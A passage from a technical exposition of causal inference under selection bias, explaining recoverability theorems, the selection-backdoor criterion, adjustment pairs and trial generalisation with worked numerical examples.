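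The paper illustrates the problem with six small graphs. In the training example, X is enrolment and Y is earnings. Z could again be living near the job centre, and W could be schooling.

| Graph | Recoverable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y, X → S, Y → S | No | Y affects S directly, and conditioning on X cannot block that arrow. |
| Hidden common cause of X and Y, no selection | Yes | The sample is random, although P(y given x) is not the causal effect. |
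| X → Y, X → S | Yes | The only path between Y and S is a fork at X. |
| X → Y → S | No | Y affects S directly. |
| X → Y, X → S, Z → X, Z → S | Yes | Every path between Y and S leaves X by an outgoing arrow, so X blocks it. |
| The same, plus W → X and W → Y | No | X is a collider on S ← Z → X ← W → Y, so conditioning on X opens this path. |

The last two graphs differ only in W, which has no arrow into S. An analyst who looks only at the direct causes of selection would reach the same conclusion for both graphs and be wrong about one.

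Some of the recoverable cases are less obvious. Suppose malaria (Y) causes fever (X), and only fever brings people to a clinic, so the graph is Y → X → S. Malaria is then more common in the clinic's records than in the population. But X blocks the path between Y and S, so malaria is as common among the clinic's feverish patients as among all feverish people. This would no longer hold if malaria also brought people to the clinic in another way, such as through chills.

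### Two populations with the same sample

If Y is independent of S given X, then P(y | x) = P(y | x, S=1) by the definition of independence, which proves one half of the theorem. The other half is harder to prove, because the failure of one method, such as backdoor adjustment, does not usually prove that all methods fail. Bareinboim and colleagues had to show that every graph that fails this independence test allows two populations with the same selected data but different values of P(y | x).

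Both populations are compatible with the graph X → Y → S. In population A, separate coin tosses decide X and Y, so P(Y=1 | x) = 0.5. Units with Y = 1 enter the data with probability 0.8 and all others with probability 0.2. In population B, P(Y=1 | x) = 0.8 and every unit enters with probability 0.5.

| Unit | Share of A | Chance of entry in A | Share of B | Chance of entry in B | Share that enters, in both |
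|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X=1, Y=1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| X=1, Y=0 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| X=0, Y=1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| X=0, Y=0 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Both populations fit the graph, since an arrow allows an effect but does not require one. Their samples are identical, so no estimator can return 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, however much data it has. Knowing the response rate does not help, because it is one half in both. The odds ratio between X and Y is recoverable in this graph, so it must be the same in both populations, and it is 1 in each.

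If the chances of entry in A are α and β instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the sample proportion is α/(α+β). The true value is still one half, so the argument works whenever α and β differ. It also covers the first graph in the earlier table, which has an extra arrow X → S, because adding an arrow only allows more populations, and A and B are still among them.

In *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference (Supplemental Material)*, Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) prove the result for all other graphs by sorting the open paths between Y and S into a few types and constructing a pair of populations for each type.

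If Y affects S through a chain of other variables, the influence weakens at each link but never disappears. Suppose that half of the population has high earnings and that each binary variable in the chain matches the one before it with probability 0.6, the link strength used in the supplement. Suppose also that the chance of entering the sample is 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the last variable. The share of high earners in the sample is then 80 per cent if earnings affect entry directly, 56 per cent with one variable in between and 51.2 per cent with two. P(y | x) is not recoverable in any of these cases, but in the last one the error is only 1.2 percentage points.

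If Y and S have a common cause, as in Y ← Z → S, the same construction works, because a fork allows exactly the same distributions as the chain Y → Z → S.

This leaves paths that conditioning on X opens, such as the one through schooling. Suppose that four ninths of the population have a lot of schooling, which fits the supplement's construction, as do the other numbers here. High earnings are found among 75 per cent of people with more schooling and 60 per cent of those with less. People with less schooling enrol with probability 0.5. People with more schooling enrol with probability 0.9 if they live near the job centre and 0.1 otherwise. Half of the population lives near the centre, and the survey reaches 80 per cent of that half and 20 per cent of the other.

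In the population, 66.7 per cent of enrolled people have high earnings, but in the sample the figure is 68.1 per cent. A random sample from a second population, in which 80 per cent of people live near the job centre and everything else is the same, would produce the same data. In that population, 68.1 per cent is the correct figure.

The theorem also holds for graphs with hidden common causes, which only give more freedom in constructing the two populations.

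The supplement also contains a procedure that lists what an analyst can recover about Y in a given graph. It stops if Y directly affects S, because no conditional probability of Y is recoverable in that case. Otherwise it starts with the distribution of Y and the remaining variables given the direct causes of S, which is always recoverable. It then removes the variables that are not ancestors of Y one by one, starting with the furthest downstream, and replaces each one in the conditioning set with its parents.

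### Adding external data

Many graphs fail the test, and then the analyst needs external data. Suppose that a set of variables C, together with X, d-separates Y from S. By the rules of probability,

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | x, c) P(c | x),

and because Y is independent of S given X and C,

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | x, c, S=1) P(c | x).

In Theorem 2, the first factor comes from the selected data and the second from external data. The theorem requires that the selected data contain X, Y and C, that the external data contain X and C together, and that X and C block all paths between Y and S.

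For example, suppose that only age affects who answers a survey, and that 80 per cent of people over 40 and 20 per cent of younger people reply. A quarter of those who enrolled in the training programme are over 40. Among participants over 40, 70 per cent have high earnings, compared with 30 per cent of younger participants. The true share of all participants with high earnings is therefore 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 40 per cent. But 57 per cent of the participants who reply are over 40, so the share in the sample is 53 per cent. The analyst can take the 70 and 30 per cent from the survey, because they are correct within each age group, and the age distribution of participants from administrative records. The formula then gives 40 per cent.

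The weights here are each age group's share of the participants. If half of the whole population is over 40, weighting by population shares instead would give 50 per cent, which is the causal effect P(y | do(x)) if age is the only confounder. The selection-backdoor criterion, which the next section explains, covers this use of external data.

*Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (2025) applies the same idea to experiments with selected participants. If some covariates separate S from the outcome people would have under a given treatment, an analyst can combine the experiment's results within each stratum of those covariates with stratum sizes from unbiased observational data. The paper includes an algorithm for finding which external variables are necessary.

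The simplest choice of C is the set of direct causes of S, because S is independent of everything else given its parents. But these may be exactly the variables that no census records. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the alternatives with a larger graph, which has seven covariates. Two of them, W1 and W2, directly affect S, and one of the paths is

S ← W1 → T1 → X ← Z3 → Y.

For example, W1 could be the region where a person lives, T1 a nearby job centre, X enrolment, Z3 schooling and Y earnings. Conditioning on X opens the path because X is a collider on it.

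- {W1, W2} works because it contains all direct causes of S.
- {W2, Z3} works because Z3 blocks the path above and W2 helps to block the others. The analyst does not need W1 at all.
- {W2, Z1, Z2} fails. It contains more variables than {W2, Z3}, but none of them blocks the path above.

### One test instead of a million

C can only contain variables that appear in both data sets. With 20 such variables, there are more than a million possible sets. Theorem 3 reduces the search to one d-separation test. The analyst takes all the shared variables that are ancestors of X, Y or S and checks whether they and X together block every path between Y and S. If they do, they can serve as C. If not, no other choice of shared variables would work.

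If some set of available variables separates Y from S given X, then the set of all available ancestors of X, Y and S does too. This is surprising at first, because conditioning on too much can open paths. But variables that are not ancestors of X, Y or S are never needed, because a path that leaves such a variable by an outgoing arrow must reach a collider further downstream, which already blocks it. Adding an ancestor C does no harm either, because it could open a path only where C is a collider, as in A → C ← B. If C is an ancestor of X, conditioning on X has already opened the collider. If C is an ancestor of Y or S, there is a directed path from C to Y or S. Either that path is open and already connects Y and S through C, or a variable in the set blocks it. That variable is a descendant of C, so conditioning on it has already opened the collider.

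The proof in the supplement converts the relevant part of the graph into an undirected graph, where removing more nodes never reconnects nodes that are already disconnected.

The set in the test is often larger than necessary. If it contains ten yes/no variables, the analyst has to estimate P(y | x, c, S=1) for 1,024 combinations at each value of x. Existing algorithms can find a minimal set, one that stops working if any variable is removed.

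### A recursion that adds nothing

Sometimes a set C separates Y from S, but the external data do not contain all of it. Then P(c | x) is itself a quantity to recover, and the analyst could try the same trick again with another set, and again if that set is missing too. Bareinboim and colleagues turned this idea into a recursive procedure. To recover P(w | z), it does the following:

1. If the external data contain all variables in W and Z, read P(w | z) from them.
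2. If W is independent of S given Z, use P(w | z, S=1).
3. Otherwise, find a minimal set C in the selected data that makes W independent of S given Z and C, and average over C. If the external data do not contain C and Z, apply the procedure to P(c | z).
4. Alternatively, split W into two parts, write P(w | z) as a product, and apply the procedure to each factor.
5. If W is a single variable and none of these steps is possible, give up.

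Theorem 4 shows that when the external data contain X but not Y, the recursive procedure recovers P(y | x) if and only if a single set of variables measured in both data sets meets the condition of Theorem 2. In this case, the recursion is no more powerful than Theorem 2.

To see why, take the graph S ← B → A → Y with X → Y, where B is region, A is industry and Y is earnings. The census records region but not industry. The procedure can average over industry and then recover the distribution of industries by averaging over region. But region already separates earnings from selection, so the analyst could have averaged over region alone from the start. In general, if C₁ separates Y from S, and C₂ separates C₁ from S, then C₂ also separates Y from S.

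Theorem 4 shows only that a particular list of moves, which omits Bayes' rule, for example, cannot do better than Theorem 2. As Bareinboim and colleagues point out, this does not prove that the condition of Theorem 2 is necessary. To prove necessity, they would have needed two populations for every graph without a suitable C, as in the proof of Theorem 1, and these populations would also have to agree on the external data.

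The case-control graph X → Y → S shows that such a proof can rest on a special case. With P(x) as external data, no set C can meet the condition, because Y affects S directly. Yet the calculation in the previous section recovered the risk among exposed people from P(x) in this graph. That calculation compares the share of exposed people among cases and non-cases, so it works only if the two shares differ. The shares are equal in populations A and B, because X and Y are unrelated. Half of the units in each population have X = 1, so P(x) does not distinguish A from B.

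With external data, one such pair is enough to make P(y | x) not recoverable, even though an analyst can compute P(y | x) whenever exposure and disease are associated. Without external data, every population with this graph in which the outcome affects entry into the sample has a counterpart with the same selected data and a different P(y | x).

### When the analyst knows how common the outcome is

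Theorem 2 needs external data on X. In medicine the reverse is common: a register shows how many people have a disease, but only the study measures all of the features. Bareinboim and colleagues handle this case with Bayes' rule. Let X₀ be the features that the external data contain and Xₘ the others. Then

P(y | x) = P(xₘ | y, x₀) P(y | x₀) / Σ_y′ P(xₘ | y′, x₀) P(y′ | x₀).

The external data provide P(y | x₀), so only P(xₘ | y, x₀) remains to be recovered, with Xₘ now as the outcome and Y as a feature. This requires a set C, possibly empty, such that Xₘ is independent of S given Y, X₀ and C. The analyst then averages P(xₘ | y, x₀, c, S=1) over P(c | y, x₀). As in Theorem 3, a single d-separation test determines whether such a set exists.

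Suppose that a study recruits patients over 60 so that half of them have a certain cancer, and that a blood marker is positive in 90 per cent of patients with the cancer and 10 per cent of the others. In the study, 90 per cent of people with a positive marker have the cancer. But according to the register, only 2 per cent of people over 60 have it. If recruitment depends only on age and the disease, the correct probability for someone over 60 with a positive marker is

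0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 15.5 per cent.

This works even though the outcome directly affects selection, which rules out recovery by Theorem 1 or Theorem 2. In the graph with seven covariates, P(y | x) is recoverable in the same way if the study measures X, Y, W1, W3 and Z3 and the external data contain all of these except X. Nobody has to measure W2, even though it also directly affects selection.

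The external data may also contain neither X nor Y. If some set C separates both of them from S, the analyst can recover their joint distribution:

P(x, y) = Σ_c P(x, y | c, S=1) P(c).

She then needs only the distribution of C in the population, for example the number of people in each age group and region. Survey researchers use this formula when they reweight their respondents to match the census. In the graph with seven covariates, either {W2, T1, Z3} or {W2, T1, Z1} can serve as C.

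### Does the analyst have to know the graph?

The main objection to these theorems is that scientists rarely know the graph. Bareinboim and colleagues reply that every method of recovery relies on such knowledge. They base this on two graphs, one with selection on the treatment (X → Y, X → S), where P(y | x) is recoverable, and one with selection on the outcome (X → Y → S), where it is not.

If the outcome does not affect entry, the sample in the table implies that P(Y=1 | x) = 0.8. If it does, the true value could be 0.5 or any other number strictly between 0 and 1, because for each value some pair of entry probabilities produces the same sample. An analyst who reports 0.8 is therefore assuming, even without drawing a graph, that there is no arrow Y → S. Reweighting respondents by age and region assumes that nothing else connects the outcome with responding. Heckman's correction relies on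 a variable that affects whether people work but not the wages they are offered.

However, this argument shows that the analyst needs some assumption beyond the data, but not that the assumption must be about the graph. Qiu and colleagues object that it can be hard in practice to locate selection in a graph. They assume instead that the variables follow distributions from a known family, such as the normal distribution, and allow selection to depend on any observed variable, including the outcome. They name the assumptions about distributions as the main limitation of their work.

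The theorems also require less knowledge of the graph than the objection suggests. To apply Theorem 1, the analyst needs to know only whether any path between Y and S stays open after conditioning on X. Two economists may agree on this even if they disagree about most of the arrows in the graph.

She can also check part of the graph against the data. As Hünermund and Bareinboim stress, a causal graph implies independences that she can test, and she can discard the graph if a test fails. With selected data, she can test only the independences that should hold among the selected units.

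P(y | x) is recoverable in the graph with arrows X → Y, X → S, Z → X and Z → S. This graph implies that Z and Y are independent given X in the sample. If earnings also affected entry, S would be a collider between Z and Y, and Z and Y would generally be associated in the sample. So if living near the job centre predicts earnings among respondents with the same enrolment status, the graph is wrong. Earnings might affect entry, living near the job centre might affect earnings directly, or schooling might affect both enrolment and earnings. In all three cases, P(y | x) is not recoverable from the sample alone.

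But the data can pass the test even when earnings affect entry. If the chance of entry is the product of one factor for Z and one for Y, then Z and Y remain independent in the sample.

### How far the data reveal selection

According to Bareinboim and colleagues, selection can rarely be detected from the data alone. For example, the sample drawn from population A with strong selection on the outcome is also a random sample from population B. Spirtes and colleagues had noted in 1995 that, with two variables, selection looks the same as causation or a hidden common cause.

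With four variables there is an exception, which Bareinboim and colleagues mention in a footnote. It comes from Zhang's work on learning graphs from data, *On the completeness of orientation rules for causal discovery* (2008). *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (Dai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest example. Suppose four variables form a ring, X1 – X2 – X4 – X3 – X1, in which neighbours are always dependent. The only independences in the data are between X1 and X4 given X2 and X3, and between X2 and X3 given X1 and X4.

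We can sketch why this requires selection by counting arrowheads. Without selection, each of the four links is either an arrow, with one arrowhead, or a hidden common cause, with two, so there are at least four arrowheads. No variable can receive two of them, because it would be a collider, and conditioning on it would make its neighbours dependent. Each variable therefore receives exactly one, so the arrows form a loop around the ring, which causal graphs do not allow. Selection avoids this problem because it links two variables without putting an arrowhead at either. For example, a school might admit pupils only if they meet four criteria, each depending on two neighbouring traits.

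Zhang proved that an extended version of the FCI algorithm finds everything about the causal structure that independences alone can determine. Learning more requires other information or assumptions.

Time order is one source of information about selection. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data*, study sequences such as melodies, in which later elements cannot cause earlier ones. Suppose that an early note is associated with a late one, and that the note just before the late one also affects it. If the early note affects the late one directly, the late note is a collider, so conditioning on it creates an association between its two causes. If the association exists only because the composer kept melodies in which the two notes fit together, the late note affects selection instead. It is then not a collider on the path that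 connects the preceding note to the early one through selection, so conditioning on it blocks that path. The data can therefore distinguish the two explanations. But the proof excludes some graph structures in which no suitable third note exists or other paths cannot be blocked, and hidden common causes require further exclusions.

Experiments can also help detect selection. *Gene Regulatory Network Inference in the Presence of Selection Bias and Latent Confounders* (2025) describes a pattern that only selection can produce. If gene X affects gene Y, changing X alters Y, but changing Y doesn't alter X. If they share only a hidden cause, changing either one doesn't affect the other. But if both affect which cells end up in the data, changing either gene shifts the distribution of the other among the selected cells. Still, *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and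 selection* (2025) points out that some pairs of causal structures can't be distinguished by any experiments on the visible variables.

A third approach compares several contexts, such as hospitals or countries. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) looks for groups of variables whose relationships change together from one context to another, and tests whether a hidden common cause or selection better explains these changes. The method assumes that selection depends only on observed variables and leaves some data in every context.

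Dai and colleagues instead assume that relationships are linear with normal errors and that selection depends on weighted sums of the variables, so they can use patterns in the covariances that survive selection. They applied the method to the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, in Canada, China and Germany. In all three countries, the results suggested that social trust affects who is in the data, perhaps because people who trust others are more willing to fill in questionnaires. In China, a person's view of science seemed to matter as well. These interpretations are plausible, but the study had no independent record of who refused to take part.

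According to the same paper, four unrelated variables have the same covariance pattern as four measurements of a single hidden trait if the sample is selected on their weighted sum. If a psychologist finds this pattern in questionnaire data, it could come from a personality trait or from how she recruited her participants.

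## One adjustment formula for confounding and selection, 2014 to 2019

A ministry that plans a training programme needs the causal effect P(y | do(x)), so its analysts must correct for confounding as well as selection. Analysts usually correct for confounding by averaging over strata of covariates, and survey researchers correct for selection by averaging over strata with census weights. In 2014 Bareinboim and colleagues gave a condition under which a single average corrects for both. Between 2017 and 2019, Juan Correa, Bareinboim and Tian determined exactly when such averages are correct.

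### The selection-backdoor criterion

Suppose age affects enrolment in the programme, earnings and the chance of answering a survey, and there are no other common causes. The programme raises the chance of high earnings by 0.1 for young people and by 0.4 for old people. Half the population is young, so the average effect is 0.25. Eighty per cent of young people and 20 per cent of old people answer the survey, so 80 per cent of respondents are young.

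An analyst who adjusts for age using only the survey gets 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16. She has removed the confounding, and the effect she finds within each age group is correct, but she has given the groups the wrong weights. If she takes the weights from the census instead, she gets 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25. In general, the formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z, S=1) P(z).

The first factor comes from the selected data and the second from external data. By Theorem 5 of the 2014 paper, the formula is correct if Z satisfies the selection-backdoor criterion. Let Z⁺ be the variables in Z that do not descend from X, and Z⁻ those that do. Let M be the variables in the selected data and T those in the external data, and read ⊥ as "is independent of". The criterion has four conditions:

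1. Z⁺ blocks every backdoor path from X to Y.
2. X and Z⁺ block every path between Z⁻ and Y, so Z⁻ ⊥ Y | X, Z⁺.
3. X and Z block every path between S and Y, so Y ⊥ S | X, Z.
4. The selected data contain X, Y and Z, and the external data contain Z, so Z ∪ {X, Y} ⊆ M and Z ⊆ T.

The first two conditions make Z a valid set for removing confounding, and the third lets the analyst take P(y | x, z) from the sample. The external data do not need to include the treatment, because the weights are P(z) and not P(z | x), so a census with no data on training programmes can supply the weights.

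The second condition rules out most consequences of the treatment. Suppose nothing confounds enrolment and earnings, but the programme works partly by getting people into full-time jobs, and only job status affects who responds. Job status and enrolment then separate earnings from selection, so the third condition holds. But an analyst who adjusts for job status compares trained and untrained people with the same job status, and so misses the part of the effect that comes from getting people into full-time jobs. The formula of Theorem 2, which uses the weights P(w | x), gives the right answer here.

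### Why equally good covariates can differ

Two sets of covariates can remove confounding equally well and still differ in whether they allow recovery. Bareinboim and colleagues show this with a small graph that has two covariates. In the age example, suppose that age affects enrolment only because the job centre invites 80 per cent of old people and 20 per cent of young people, and people who get an invitation are more likely to enrol. The graph then contains the path

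X ← invitation ← age → Y,

and both age and invitation block it. With a random sample, the analyst could adjust for either and get 0.25.

With the survey, only adjusting for age works. Among people with the same invitation and enrolment status, younger people are still more likely to respond, so the sample gives the wrong average effect for each group.

| Group | Old people in population | Average effect | Old people in sample | Average effect in sample |
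|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 80% | 0.34 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Not invited | 20% | 0.16 | 6% | 0.12 |

Half of the population received an invitation. If the analyst knows this from the job centre's files and weights the two groups accordingly, she gets 0.18 instead of 0.25, because the effects she is averaging are wrong even though her weights are correct.

### Exact conditions for adjustment

The selection-backdoor criterion is sufficient, but Correa and Bareinboim (2017) showed with a counterexample in *Causal Effect Identification by Adjustment under Confounding and Selection Biases* that it is not necessary. The counterexample fits a case where a drug X affects recovery Y and also raises blood pressure (Z1), which causes headaches (Z2). Headaches bring patients to the clinic that collects the data, and unmeasured frailty affects both headaches and recovery.

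Headaches are a consequence of the drug and are associated with recovery, so {Z1, Z2} fails the second condition. The formula is still correct for this set. Among people who take the drug, blood pressure alone does not predict recovery, so weighting by the blood pressure of the whole population does not bias the result. Among people with the same blood pressure, the drug does not affect headaches, so the population's distribution of headaches is also the right one to use.

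Correa and Bareinboim replaced the criterion with an exact one. If the external data contain all of Z, the formula is correct in every model that fits the graph if and only if:

- No variable in Z lies on a causal path from X to Y or descends from a variable on such a path, apart from X itself.
- Z blocks all non-causal paths between X and Y, meaning all paths except those whose arrows lead from X to Y.
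- X and Z block all paths between Y and S.

They also asked when an analyst can do without external data and take the weights from the sample:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z, S=1) P(z | S=1).

In the wording of a follow-up paper in 2018, this formula is correct if and only if the first condition above holds, Z and S together block all non-causal paths between X and Y, and two further conditions hold:

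- If someone set X by intervention, Y would be independent of S.
- If X affects selection, there is no open backdoor path between X and Y, even before any adjustment.

The age example violates the condition about intervention, because age affects both earnings and responding. So the sample would give the wrong average even if the ministry assigned the programme by lottery.

The condition about treatments that affect selection applies when confounding and selection, each manageable alone, occur together. Suppose that motivation affects both enrolment and earnings, and that enrolment affects entry into the data. If the sample were random, adjusting for motivation would be enough. If a lottery decided enrolment, selection on enrolment would cause no bias. Now suppose that half of the population is motivated, that 80 per cent of motivated people and 20 per cent of the others enrol, and that the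 data contain everyone who enrolled but only a quarter of the rest. Motivated people then make up 68 per cent of the sample. If the programme raises the chance of high earnings by 0.2 for motivated people and does nothing for the others, the average effect is 0.10, but adjustment within the sample gives 0.136. To correct this, the analyst needs external data on motivation.

### When external data make the answer worse

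In some graphs, only sample weights are correct, not population weights. Suppose that half of the population has good contacts, which are unmeasured, and that 80 per cent of them and 20 per cent of the others have high earnings, whether they enrol or not. Independently, half of the population lives near the job centre, and the survey reaches 80 per cent of them and 20 per cent of the others. People have heard of the programme if they have good contacts or live nearby, and those who have heard of it are more likely to enrol.

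Whether someone has heard of the programme (Z) is a confounder, because it affects enrolment and shares a cause, contacts, with earnings. It is also a collider between contacts and living nearby, so adjusting for it links earnings to selection. Among respondents who have heard of the programme, 53.3 per cent have high earnings, compared with 20 per cent of those who have not. The correct figure is 50 per cent, with or without the programme.

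Weighting by the sample, where 90 per cent have heard of the programme, gives 0.9 × 0.533 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50. Weighting by the population, where 75 per cent have heard of it, gives 0.75 × 0.533 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.45. The sample weights give the correct answer because living nearby is unrelated to earnings, so the respondents would have the same earnings as everyone else if a lottery decided enrolment. The analyst therefore only has to remove the confounding among the respondents, which requires the respondents' own distribution of Z.

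### Adjustment pairs

These criteria cover two extremes, with external data on either all of the covariates or none. In 2018, Correa, Tian and Bareinboim covered the cases in between in *Generalized Adjustment Under Confounding and Selection Biases*. Their example is a hospital study of a drug, where a genetic condition is a confounder and patients with severe headaches are more likely to come to the hospital. The 2017 criteria require population data on the genetic condition, which would take many genetic tests. Data on headaches are sufficient and much easier to find.

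Suppose that 20 per cent of the population has the genetic condition, and that 80 per cent of carriers and 20 per cent of the others have headaches. Half of the people with headaches and a tenth of the rest go to the hospital. The drug raises the chance of recovery by 0.1 for carriers and 0.4 for others, which is 0.34 on average. In the hospital data, 37 per cent of patients are carriers, so adjustment within the sample gives 0.29. But if only headaches affect who comes to the hospital, the hospital data give the correct share of carriers among people with headaches (50 per cent) and among people without them (5.9 per cent). If a population survey shows that 32 per cent of people have headaches, the share of carriers in the population must be 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.059 = 20 per cent. The analyst can then compute the correct average effect, 0.34, without testing anyone outside the hospital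 for the condition.

An adjustment pair consists of a set of covariates Z and a subset Z^T for which the analyst uses external data. If r stands for the values of the remaining covariates in Z, the formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z, S=1) P(r | z^T, S=1) P(z^T).

To state the conditions, Correa and colleagues use the proper backdoor graph, which they get by deleting the first arrow of every causal path from X to Y. The formula is correct in every model that fits the selection graph if and only if:

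1. No variable in Z lies on a causal path from X to Y or descends from a variable on such a path, apart from X itself.
2. Z and S together block all non-causal paths between X and Y.
3. Z^T blocks all paths between Y and S in the proper backdoor graph.

These conditions are equivalent to those for selected data alone when Z^T is empty, and to those for complete external data when Z^T contains all of Z. The third condition explains why population weights fail in the example about contacts. Earnings and selection are separated in the proper backdoor graph when Z^T is empty, but putting the collider into Z^T connects them. Correa and colleagues give a graph with two treatments and three covariates in which external data on one covariate are enough, while using external data on another would make the formula wrong. *Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Sample Selection Bias* applies the 2018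 criterion to disparities in who gets onto the waiting list for a liver transplant.

### Listing all valid pairs

An analyst may want to compare several valid pairs, since some covariates are cheaper to measure or give more precise estimates, but there can be too many pairs to list. For example, suppose 20 non-causal paths connect treatment and outcome, with two covariates on each. Blocking each path with either covariate or both gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sets Z.

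The 2018 algorithm therefore produces the pairs one at a time, with a guaranteed short wait for each. It picks a covariate and splits the problem into pairs that include it in Z and pairs that do not. Before entering a branch, it tests whether the branch can contain a valid Z and a valid Z^T, and skips the branch if not. Once Z is complete, it searches for Z^T among the members of Z in the same way. If it did not test for both sets from the start, it could spend exponential time on sets Z that have no matching Z^T.

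With n variables and m arrows, finding the first pair, or each next one, takes time at most proportional to n(n + m), as does establishing that no pair exists. An analyst who needs only one pair can construct it directly in time proportional to n + m. She puts into Z every variable the first condition allows that is an ancestor of X, Y or S in the proper backdoor graph. She puts into Z^T the variables in Z that are ancestors of Y or S in that graph and for which she has external data. For confounding alone, the ancestors of X and Y would be enough.

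### Complete among adjustment formulas

These criteria are complete in a narrower sense than Theorem 1 of 2014, which rules out every method when its test fails. If no adjustment pair is valid, the analyst knows only that every formula of this form gives a wrong answer in some population that fits the graph. Correa and Bareinboim acknowledge this and defend the restriction on the grounds that adjustment is the method most empirical researchers use.

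When adjusting for covariates cannot recover an effect, a different kind of formula may still do so. *Constructing g-computation estimators* (2025) gives an example that uses three nested averages. The next section covers algorithms that search for such formulas. Qiu and colleagues later showed that the graphical criteria are special cases of their condition on families of distributions.

### Trials whose participants are not a random sample

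Randomisation removes confounding, but the participants in a trial are rarely a random sample of the people who will later receive the treatment. In 2015 Pearl called the question of how far trials generalise one of the most crucial in causal inference. *Adjustment Criteria for Generalizing Experimental Findings* (Correa, Tian and Bareinboim, 2019) gives the conditions under which an adjustment formula can generalise a trial's results.

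They begin with a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) case. In several randomised trials, young people on antidepressants had about twice as many suicidal thoughts and behaviours as those in the control groups, and the FDA issued a strict warning on the drugs' labels. Reports then suggested that prescriptions had fallen and suicidal events among young people had increased. Several observational studies also found that the drugs lowered the risk of suicide. One possible explanation is that the trials excluded young people with a high baseline risk of suicide. Another is that the participants differed from ordinary patients in ethnicity, race and income.

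Correa and colleagues treat the exclusion of high-risk patients as selection, with an arrow from baseline risk into S. For differences between the trial population and the target population they add a second kind of node, T, with an arrow into each variable whose distribution or causes may differ. If P* denotes probabilities in the target population, the formula is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, S=1) P*(z).

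In this case, Z would contain baseline risk and the background factors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drugs raise the rate of suicidal events from 2 to 4 per cent among low-risk patients and lower it from 20 to 12 per cent among high-risk patients. If 1 per cent of trial participants are high-risk, the rate in the trial is 4.1 per cent with the drugs and 2.2 per cent without them. If 30 per cent of ordinary patients are high-risk, their rates are 6.4 per cent with the drugs and 7.4 per cent without them, so the drugs lower the average rate in this group.

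This calculation depends on the 1 per cent. If the trials had excluded every high-risk patient, they would contain no information about the effect on this group, and no choice of weights could recover it. Lack of overlap is therefore a serious obstacle in the trials that motivate the method.

For a single treatment, a set Z is valid if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. In the graph without arrows into X, Z and X together separate Y from S and T.
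2. Some variables in Z may be consequences of the treatment that still predict the outcome, given the treatment and the covariates that it does not affect. These variables must be independent of the treatment given the rest of Z.

The trial has removed backdoor paths, so no condition about them is needed. If Z contains only variables that the treatment cannot affect, the second condition holds automatically.

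When patients drop out of a trial, it can be necessary to adjust for consequences of the treatment. In another example from the paper, a gene therapy for leukaemia lowers the number of blood cells, which can lead to anaemia and infections, and patients with these symptoms leave the trial. Unmeasured factors affect both the symptoms and the leukaemia, so the patients who stay differ from those who leave. If there are no other hidden common causes, adjusting for background factors, blood cell count and symptoms recovers the treatment's effect.

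But the second condition fails if unmeasured factors also affect both who would choose the therapy outside the trial and who develops symptoms. The weights come from the target population, where nobody randomises the therapy, so people there with the same blood count but different treatments would also differ in their symptoms for reasons unrelated to the therapy. No other set is valid either, although Karvanen (2022), in *Generalizing experimental findings*, derived a correct formula of another kind for this graph.

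Correa and colleagues prove that when the two populations differ but there is no selection, the analyst never needs to adjust for consequences of the treatment, because any valid set contains a smaller valid set without them. With several treatments at once, the covariates must have an order in which each passes an independence test given the ones before it. A simple procedure checks for such an order by removing one suitable covariate at a time, and it does not matter which suitable covariate is removed first. The paper also gives an algorithm that lists all valid sets with a short wait between them.

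### Counterfactual graphs

*Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* proposes a different test for trials, based on a twin network. This graph contains two copies of the causal graph, one for the actual world and one for a hypothetical world in which everyone receives treatment x. Both copies share the same background factors, because they describe the same people. The analyst checks whether Z separates S in the actual world from Y*, the outcome in the hypothetical world. If it does, then

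P(Y*) = Σ_z P(Y* | z, S=1) P(z).

In the training graph X → Y → S, the test fails without covariates because the path S ← Y ← U_Y → Y* connects S to Y* through U_Y, the background factor of earnings.

The paper tests the formula on a simulated trial of a new pneumonia drug, in which severely ill patients enter with probability 0.7 and mildly ill patients with probability 0.3. The true recovery rates are 81 per cent with the new drug and 60 per cent with the standard one. Among the participants, the rates are 77 and 53 per cent. Reweighting to a population in which half of the patients are severely ill gives 82 and 61 per cent. The remaining error comes from the sample size of about 2,000 patients.

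The abstract calls the criteria complete, but the theorems show only that they are sufficient. The paper also gives a graph in which no set of covariates passes the test. Treatment also affects selection in that graph, which is a problem because the formula requires the outcome that everyone in the data would have under treatment x, including participants who received something else. A trial with drop-out measures the outcome only among patients who received x and stayed, and they may differ from the other participants. If recruitment happens before treatment and nobody drops out, the two quantities are the same, and the formula is the 2019 formula for a target population that differs from the trial only through selection. All of the paper's simulations are of this kind.

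## Algorithms that decide recoverability, 2015 to 2019

Even when no adjustment formula is valid, another kind of formula may recover the effect. In 2015 Bareinboim and Tian found an exact condition for recoverability in graphs where every common cause is measured, and wrote an algorithm called RC for graphs with hidden common causes. Correa, Tian and Bareinboim (2019), in *Identification of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias*, proved that RC finds a formula whenever the selected data determine the effect. They also built a second algorithm, IDSB, which uses external data as well.

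### When every common cause is measured

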